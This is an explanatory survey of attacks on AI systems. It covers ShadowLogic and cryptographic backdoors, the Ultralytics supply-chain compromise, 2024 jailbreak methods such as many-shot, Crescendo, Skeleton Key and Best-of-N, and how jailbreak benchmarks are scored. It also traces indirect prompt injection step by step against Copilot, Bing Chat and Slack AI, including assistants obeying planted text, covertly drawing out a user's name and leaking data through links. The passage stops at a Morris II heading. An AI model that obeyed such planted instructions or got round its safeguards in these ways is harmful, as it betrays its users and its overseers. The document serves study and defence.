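In October 2024, *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) described a backdoor that needs neither malicious Python code nor poisoned training data. The three researchers, who worked at HiddenLayer, put the backdoor in the model's computational graph, which specifies the operations the model performs on data and their order. A typical graph for an image classifier includes multiplications by the learned parameters, additions and comparisons, and ends with one score for each class. Some file formats, including ONNX, store this graph along with the parameters. Developers use ONNX to move finished models between software libraries.

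An attacker who can edit the file adds a second branch to the graph. The input goes to both branches, and the new one only checks for the trigger. If *s*ₖ(*x*) is the model's normal score for class *k*, the altered model computes

*s*ₖ(*x*) + *T*(*x*) · *c*ₖ

where *T*(*x*) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and *c*ₖ is a number chosen by the attacker. Suppose a photo of a dog scores 12 for "German shepherd" and 1 for "tench", a kind of fish. If *c* is 100 for "tench" and 0 for every other class, the trigger raises the fish's score to 101 and the model answers "tench". Without the trigger, nothing changes.

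Wickens and colleagues put a backdoor in ResNet, a standard image classifier, using a red square as the trigger. The altered model labelled all 11 test pictures containing the square as tench, while the original model labelled them correctly. They also put a backdoor in YOLO, an object detector, which made it stop reporting a person when a cup was in the same scene. An attacker could trigger this backdoor by carrying a cup past a camera.

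A third version made Phi-3, a small language model, produce a fixed sentence after a trigger phrase. This was harder because the model receives the prompt's tokens only on the first step of generating its answer. The backdoor therefore leaves a marker in the model's cache, which stores calculations from earlier tokens, and checks for the marker at each later step.

### Why a graph backdoor can survive fine-tuning

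Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters but keeps its operations. In the formula above, neither the test *T* nor the number *c*ₖ is a trainable parameter. *T*(*x*) is also 0 for all clean training examples, so the extra branch doesn't affect the loss and training doesn't compensate for it. A backdoor made by poisoning is more fragile because it consists of ordinary parameters, which fine-tuning can overwrite.

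Wickens and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their backdoors would persist, but they didn't report a test. Two colleagues at HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu, tested the claim in *Persistent Backdoors* (2025). They used a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person. They built one version with a graph backdoor and another with a backdoor added by fine-tuning on poisoned pictures, then fine-tuned both on clean data.

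| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Poisoned-data backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Poisoned-data backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the whole effect of the poisoned-data backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu understate this when they say that it more than halved the backdoor's success, because the network with no backdoor also gave the attacker's answer on 36.2% of the pictures with the trigger.

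The test supports the explanation, but it covered only one small network, and the poisoned-data backdoor was weak and lowered clean accuracy by nine points. In a later paper with the same title as the original post, *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used a trigger phrase to switch off language models' refusals. They recorded the activations for 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and used the average difference to find a direction associated with refusal. When the trigger appeared, the altered graph changed the activations along this direction. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 and 70% in a version of Llama 3.2, and answers took only about 1.2% longer. The team didn't test whether this backdoor survives fine-tuning.

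It's also unclear who would need such a backdoor, since anyone with the model's file can switch off the refusals in their own copy. The backdoor would be more useful to someone who wants harmful answers from another company's service and can first get that company to install the altered file.

The basic idea is older than ShadowLogic. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put a backdoor in the code that defines a network's architecture, so that it would survive even if the user retrained the network from scratch. They added a direct path from the input image to a late layer. When the image contained a small checkerboard pattern, this path sent very large numbers into that layer and disrupted everything after it.

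The team first trained the backdoored network on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, then reset all its parameters and trained it on pictures of faces. The checkerboard still reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing, whereas two kinds of backdoor stored in parameters disappeared. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the retrained network will give, because they don't know what its parameters will be. Anyone who inspects the architecture can also see the path from the input to the late layer.

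Inspection also works against ShadowLogic, since its extra branch is visible in the graph, and HiddenLayer sells a scanner that looks for such changes. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring recommend that developers publish a hash (a short code that changes if the data is altered) of the full graph, because a hash of the parameters alone would miss the attack. A hash of the whole file would also work. None of these helps if the attacker originally published the model, because then there is no clean version to compare it with.

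### Backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect

In the theoretical paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to change the decision on any application by slightly altering the form, such as changing the last digits of the requested amount. The bank wants to know whether the model contains such a backdoor.

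"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results, which differ in what the bank is allowed to examine.

If the bank can only send queries, the company can put a backdoor in any classifier by using digital signatures. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the model. It treats most of the application as a message *m* and a few unimportant digits as a possible signature *z*:

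- if *z* is a valid signature of *m*, the model gives the answer the company wants
- otherwise, the model gives its normal answer

The bank could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor, because finding one would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. But if the bank can look inside the model, it may notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide.

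Like this construction, ShadowLogic adds a branch that checks the input and takes over the output. Wickens and colleagues seem to have missed the resemblance, since they describe the 2022 work as relying on poisoned data or fine-tuning. The signature method can alter a finished classifier without any training data.

The other result covers a bank that can see all the parameters and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer whose parameters come from a random number generator. Each unit computes cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)), where *g* is a list of random numbers, and the network adds up these values with learned weights. A positive total means "approve" and a negative one means "reject".

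The company follows the training procedure except in how it chooses the lists *g*. It picks a secret list *k* and chooses each *g* so that the product *g* · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total also changes sign, so a rejection becomes an approval.

The doctored lists look random to anyone who doesn't know *k*. The proof that no efficient test can tell them from random lists assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some newer encryption systems depend on the same kind of problem. But anyone who obtains an application both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*, then use the backdoor on any application.

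*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this second result covers only networks with a single layer whose parameters come from a known random distribution, while the networks people use have many layers and go through much more training. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended it to deep networks under different assumptions. Their extension requires that honest developers also scramble their models before release, using a very strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. This method is still impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

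Later work studies more ordinary models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports extending the 2022 approach to ResNet and vision transformers, a newer type of image model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also covers deep networks whose parameters can be inspected.

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the customer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, but a company that knows about the defence can design a backdoor that needs a larger one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and Shafer (2024) prove that a customer can remove every backdoor just by querying the model, provided that the correct answers roughly follow a function built from a limited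 number of strong wave-like patterns. Real loan decisions may not meet this condition.

### The Ultralytics compromise

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, affected users but didn't depend on any of these techniques. According to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, the package had almost 60 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole package, not just the malicious versions.

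The attacker got in through GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and publishes software. A change proposed on GitHub comes from a "branch", whose name the proposer can choose. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* explains that the attacker put commands in branch names and GitHub Actions ran them. This is the same type of flaw as SQL injection.

With this access, the attacker modified the finished package to include a program that downloaded cryptocurrency mining software, starting with version 8.3.41 on 4 December. The developers tried to fix the problem, but their new version was also infected. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that the attacker used a stolen access token to publish two more infected versions that weekend. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics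 Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the infected packages were available for more than 12 hours in total.

Users noticed that the published package didn't match the code on GitHub, and one said their processor was running at 100%. HiddenLayer reported that Google had banned some users from Colab, its online programming service, for suspected abuse. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), published by PyPI, the website that distributed the package, traces the attack to the automated workflow and the stolen token, and says the attacker didn't exploit a security flaw in PyPI itself.

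In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious program to PyPI under the name torchtriton, the name of a component needed by test versions of PyTorch, a popular AI package. The standard installer installed the PyPI copy instead of the real component, and the program collected user names, system settings and files from people's home folders. Reports from March 2026 describe a compromise of another package, LiteLLM, which lets programs call many companies' language models through a single interface.

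### Are ordinary software attacks more practical?

Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories write that cyber attacks on an AI system are "often more practical to achieve" than mathematical ones. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who argued that real attackers don't compute gradients. The events of 2024 seem to support this view. The Ultralytics attacker reached real users by exploiting a known flaw in an automated workflow, whereas Sleepy Pickle and ShadowLogic remained demonstrations and the work on undetectable backdoors was mostly mathematical.

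But Smith and Ingram add the condition "assuming cyber access", and that access is often the hardest part to get. Someone who can already replace files on a company's server has little need for an adversarial example. A phisher trying to get past a detector lacks that access and can only change the web page.

The Ultralytics attacker wanted computing power, which fooling an image classifier would not have provided, and could have used any popular package whose users had fast computers. The case shows that AI developers are vulnerable to ordinary software attacks. The attacker didn't try to change a model's answers, so the case is not evidence that such attacks are the easiest way to do that.

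Mining software is also easy to notice because it slows down the computer. If the infected package had instead changed the object detector's output for images containing a certain pattern, processor use would have stayed normal and Google would have had no reason to ban anyone. Someone could still have found the mismatch between the package and the code on GitHub.

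## Jailbreaks in 2024: prompts that defeat safety training

Anyone with a chatbot account can attempt a jailbreak by typing a prompt, without access to the model's files or training data. Users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media from its first release.

### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

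Competing objectives arise because a chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a user can make a harmful request and ask the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction about the opening looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would very rarely follow such an opening in the text the model learned from, so the model tends to answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreement with a simple greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

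Mismatched generalisation happens because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few examples of refusing a request in Base64. The model could therefore understand an encoded request and answer it without refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and on over 96% of the full set. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate. They also predicted that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because they pick up more skills that safety training may not cover.

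This explanation is still used, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to combined attacks, proposing that techniques a model resists individually may work together because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

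### The automated suffix search

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which automates the trick of making a model agree first. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a harmful request, that makes the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can, so the method replaces them. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token in the suffix, tries several hundred single replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

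*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran the search with a 20-token suffix and 250 steps of 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates in all. The search needs white-box access, but Zou and colleagues found that suffixes computed on open models also worked on some closed ones.

These suffixes usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter, and developers can train models to resist them. By 2024 they had become much less effective. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the well-known jailbreaks of 2024 don't require the attacker to compute gradients.

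### Persuasion and ASCII art

In January 2024, Zeng and colleagues listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority and misrepresentation, and had a language model use them to rewrite harmful requests. They reported that over 92% of requests succeeded within ten attempts on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4. This is a case of competing objectives, since a chatbot should help a nurse who asks about overdoses but can't check whether the user is a nurse.

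Persuasion also worked in other teams' tests, though the results varied. Nguyen and colleagues used five persuasion techniques and a judge to check responses for useful content. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna 7B, 36% of those to Qwen3 8B and 22% of those to Llama 2 7B.

ArtPrompt, published by Jiang and colleagues in February 2024, replaces the sensitive word in a request with ASCII art, a picture of the word made from keyboard characters. A filter that searches for the word won't detect it, and safety training is unlikely to have covered ASCII art. The team tested five models and reported that the attack succeeded on about half of the requests on average, again as judged by a GPT model. Mismatched generalisation doesn't fully explain this result, because the models were poor at reading ASCII art. Decoding the picture may also draw a model's attention away from the harmful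 purpose.

### Long prompts and long conversations

In April 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits the long inputs that newer models accept. The attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. Language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, so the invented conversations can teach the model to comply.

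A few examples had little effect, but the attack's success rate rose steadily as the number of examples increased to 256. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable because they learn faster from examples. Further safety training only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. In one test, classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model reduced the success rate from 61% to 2%.

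Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan at Microsoft also published that April, spreads the attack over several turns. The user starts with a harmless question about the subject, then repeatedly asks the model to expand on something in its last answer. Each step is small, so a filter that checks messages separately may find nothing wrong, and the model is continuing from its own text. The team got harmful answers from models by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In an automated version, one language model conducted the conversation and others judged the results.

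### Skeleton Key and KROP

Microsoft announced a jailbreak called Skeleton Key in June 2024. The user claims that the setting is safe and asks the model to add a warning to dangerous answers instead of refusing. If the model accepts this change to its rules, the user can ask for forbidden material directly, without disguising the request. The weakness resembles the one behind prompt injection, since the developer's rules and a user's claims about those rules reach the model as the same kind of text.

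Microsoft tested seven models from six companies in April and May, with requests on topics such as explosives and bioweapons. It reported that six of the models complied and that the seventh, GPT-4, resisted unless the amended rules were in the system prompt. The company published no success rate, so its result can't be compared with the percentages for other attacks.

HiddenLayer's KROP (Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting), from the same month, gets around filters with indirect references. It is named after a hacking technique that assembles an attack from code already present in a program, and it does the same with facts the model learned in training. If a filter blocked the word "Paris", for example, a user could write "the city with the Eiffel Tower" and the model would supply the name. A filter can catch this only if it has roughly as much knowledge as the model. Wei and colleagues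 made a similar argument in 2023, that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

HiddenLayer demonstrated KROP on an image generator and on an application connected to a database, but didn't measure how often it works. A third party could also use the technique in instructions hidden in a document.

### Best-of-N and the arithmetic of repetition

Hughes, Price and colleagues showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024) that an attacker can succeed without any particular insight into the model. Their program randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters in a harmful request while keeping it readable. It sends the result to the model, uses another model to judge the answer, and repeats this with new variations until one succeeds or it reaches the limit of *N* attempts.

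The team tested the attack on 159 requests from a standard test set. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A run with a limit of 100 attempts cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the answers first, then read every answer it had flagged. They counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information. The same approach worked on pictures of text and on spoken requests.

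If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a model refuses 99 times out of 100 (*p* = 1%), the chance that all of an attacker's *N* = 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 459 attempts, that chance rises to 99%.

The measured success rates rise much more slowly than this formula predicts. In the table below, the second column is calculated for requests that all have a 0.5% chance of success per attempt. The third is calculated for an invented mix of 100 requests, in which 40 have a 2% chance per attempt, 35 have a 0.1% chance and 25 have a 0.001% chance.

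| Attempts per request | Same chance for all | Mixed chances | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% (unaltered request) |
| 100 | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| 6,000 | over 99.9% | 76% | 74% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 77% | 78% |

The easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the average rises ever more slowly, even though each request follows the simple formula. An invented mixture of requests could be adjusted to match almost any such curve, so measurements of real requests are better evidence. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the requests from the Best-of-N experiment one by one. Each followed the formula, but the chances of success differed widely, and a small share of very hard requests slowed the average. The same requests also tend to be hard for different models, since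 Hughes and colleagues found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most models' rankings of difficulty.

Hughes and colleagues described the average success rate, ASR, with a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ *aN*^−*b*

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side falls from 0.89 after 100 attempts to 0.25 after 10,000, which makes *b* about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore roughly halves it. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the team predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

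The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent *b* slowly increases with the number of attempts. The argument is based on experiments with five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. If it is right, a forecast that keeps *b* fixed will underestimate a persistent attacker. That agrees with the original experiment, in which the forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. But Biroli mostly added noise to the numbers inside the models instead of altering the text, so the result may not apply exactly to commercial chatbots.

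A Best-of-N prompt that succeeds once often fails when reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again under normal settings, the prompts worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. The attack also sends thousands of near-copies of one request, so the detectors used against black-box evasion might catch it.

### How benchmarks score a jailbreak

Many early researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, such as an apology. This test is easy to run, but it counts nonsense, evasions and off-topic answers as successes. Three benchmarks from 2024 offered stricter judges and shared sets of requests.

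*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. For most requests, a classifier that they fine-tuned from a language model decides whether the answer shows the harmful behaviour. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), this classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does.

JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, also uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether an attack succeeded on each of 100 harmful requests. It adds 100 harmless requests on similar topics, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Researchers who submit an attack supply the prompts so others can check the result.

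StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer is. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating for both qualities. A vague but convincing answer with ratings of 2 and 4 scores 0.5.

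Souly, Lu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average. Scores from a commonly used GPT-4 judge were 0.21 too high, while those from HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT were about 0.01 too high.

They then scored 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests. Only six averaged more than 0.3 on GPT-4o, and most did much worse than their inventors had claimed. But an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would average 0.95, so the model was still highly vulnerable.

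The scores are low partly because of refusals and partly because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. The team tested the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. A user who hides a request in an unusual encoding may therefore get a poor answer instead of a refusal. This matters most for difficult tasks, where someone misusing the model needs its full ability.

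Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can still matter. They tried eight attacks with 50 requests on each of the three models mentioned above, and used three judges. Four of the attacks had these average success rates:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
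| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Suffix search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

Translation scored highest of the eight attacks with the first two judges and lowest with the third. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Compared with the StrongREJECT criteria, the fine-tuned classifier scored translation much higher and persuasion much lower, so it isn't consistently stricter or looser. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their judges against human ratings, and they applied the StrongREJECT criteria with a different model from the original one. The scores in the last column therefore can't be treated as ground truth either, although they are the closest to measuring what an attacker wants.

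Repeated attempts make a judge's mistakes more likely to inflate the success rate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. After 100 attempts per request, about 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer and be counted as successes. This is why Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. The success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase, but 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria.

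### Training the model's internal activations

In June 2024, Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, a form of training that targets the activations a model has when it writes something harmful. Ordinary safety training instead teaches the model to refuse certain prompts, so an attacker can always look for a prompt the training doesn't cover.

The developer runs harmful text through the original model and records its activations. Training then pushes the new model's activations for that text in an unrelated direction, while keeping those for ordinary text unchanged. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the answer should turn into nonsense, whatever the prompt.

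Circuit breakers helped, but they didn't stop repeated attempts. Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of similar size. It reached 67% on Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, but only after the researchers tuned the system prompt. In 2025, adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions.

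### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer. This addresses competing objectives fairly directly, because a classifier isn't trained to be helpful. The output classifier can also catch disguised requests, because the harmful answer is often in plain language. An attacker can try to get around it by asking for an encoded answer.

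Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, they reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24% and refused slightly more harmless requests.

Anthropic tested the approach with public bounties, a harder test because people can adapt. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week with eight questions. Four people got through all eight, and one of them had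 found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe the next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its exchange classifier reads the question and answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in context. To save computation, the system sends only suspicious conversations to a second, more computationally intensive classifier. It also uses probes on the model's activations, similar to those that detected the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. Paid testers, government institutes in the UK and US, and the research group FAR.AI tried to break versions of the system.

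OpenAI also uses several layers of safeguards. In Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-5.6*, the company describes trained refusals, checks while the model is writing, account monitoring and restricted access, and says no single safeguard is enough against a determined user.

Public bounties in 2026 provide less evidence about jailbreaks. OpenAI's public safety bounty, announced in March, excludes them, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The company handles some jailbreaks, such as those involving biological risks, in private campaigns that participants must apply to join. In October, Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reported a new public contest aimed at agents, with $300,000 in prizes, but there were no results yet.

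### How hard are current models to jailbreak?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team looks for universal jailbreaks that support a harmful project over many questions, rather than for a single offensive answer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that the team had found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder for some models. In one comparison, a jailbreak for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long to find on one model as on another released six months earlier.

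FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological or cyber attacks. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results:

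| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's zeros don't contradict AISI's finding, because FAR.AI used known techniques, which developers can prepare for, while AISI's experts also look for new ones. Even for known techniques, finding no universal jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist. If 0.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, a search of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound based on an unsuccessful search, so nobody knows the actual cost for those two models.

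Still, a gap this wide between models on the same test is hard to attribute to chance or to the judge. The gap also limits what the stronger safeguards can achieve, because a user refused by one model can try the same request on another.

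## Hidden instructions in emails, web pages and documents, from March 2024

An attacker who can't type into someone else's chatbot can still give it instructions by hiding them in an email, shared file or web page that it reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the attack and tested most of the forms it took in 2024.

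Researchers built mock assistants on two OpenAI models, with tools for searching, handling email and saving notes. The tools returned prepared content and couldn't reach any real system. Planted text made a mock assistant forward that text to the user's contacts, fetch new instructions from an attacker's server, or save in its notes an instruction that took effect again in a later session.

The team also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own computers, so the public could not come across them. The instructions were to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. Without being told how, Bing Chat made small talk about the user's job and then offered a link that contained the name. Bing Chat then ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but it did not block similar text in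 a web page.

Greshake and colleagues gave examples of what could go wrong but did not report success rates. In 2024, other researchers produced the same effects in products that people used at work.

### A theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's emails and files. In August 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on it on his blog, in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. It has five steps:

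1. **Planted text.** The attacker sends the victim an email or shares a document that contains instructions, perhaps in white letters on a white background.
2. **Retrieval.** The victim asks Copilot about the document, or Copilot finds it while searching for something else. Either way, the text becomes part of the model's input.
3. **Obedience.** The model follows the planted instructions as if they were part of the user's request.
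4. **Access to private data.** The instructions call for another email, such as one with a login code. Copilot searches for it without asking the user.
5. **An outward channel.** Copilot adds the email's contents to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and displays it as a link. If the victim clicks, the browser sends the whole address to the server, and the attacker reads the contents in the server's records.

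Copilot searches the victim's mailbox with the victim's own permissions. The attacker never accesses the mailbox directly, so the usual rules about who may read which email don't stop the attack.

A link containing the text of an email would look suspicious, so Rehberger made the email text invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that duplicate the basic letters, digits and punctuation marks. The letter A is number 65, for example, and its tag is 917,569. Many programs display nothing for a tag, but a language model still receives it. Rehberger's planted text included one example of a link with hidden tags, and Copilot encoded the stolen email the same way. The victim saw only a short, ordinary address. Attackers can also use tags to hide the planted instructions from human readers.

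Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the report a day later as low severity. In February he sent a complete attack that stole sales figures, and in March one that stole login codes for Slack. By July neither attack worked. Microsoft didn't answer his question about what it had changed, but Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, so the fix probably acted on the fifth step. Planted text could still control an answer. Rehberger describes only demonstrations and reports no theft from a real user.

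### Three conditions for data theft

In June 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. He called the combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. But an email assistant has to read the user's mail, including mail from strangers, to be useful. Companies have mostly tried to close the outward channel instead, as Microsoft appears to have done.

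The difficulty is that software sends out requests in many ways. If a program loads an image from the attacker's server, the image's address can carry data just as a link can, and the user doesn't have to click. Willison (2024) passed on a warning from Rehberger about link previews. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch every link in a message to show a preview. If a chatbot posts a link with private data in the address, fetching the preview sends the data out before anyone has read the message.

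### Slack AI

Slack, a workplace messaging service, has an assistant that answers questions from the messages a user is allowed to read, including those in every public channel, even ones the user has never joined. The security company PromptArmor showed how to exploit this access in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

In the demonstration, a developer keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel with no other members and posts a message there. The message mentions the key, so that a search for the key will find it, with instructions for the assistant to put the key into a link. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both the developer's message and the attacker's, and shows an error with a link for logging in again. Clicking the link sends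 the key to the attacker, who didn't need to know where the key was stored.

The victim would have had trouble tracing the theft. Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's private channel, and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, because all members are supposed to be able to search public channels. They are, but the harm came from what the assistant did with the message after retrieving it. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) released a patch within hours. Slack said that the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It didn't say which step the patch changed.

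The attacker needed an account in the workspace, which limited the attack. But on 14 August Slack AI also began reading uploaded files. PromptArmor hadn't tested this route, but argued that an outsider could now hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it.

### Morris II, an email that copies itself

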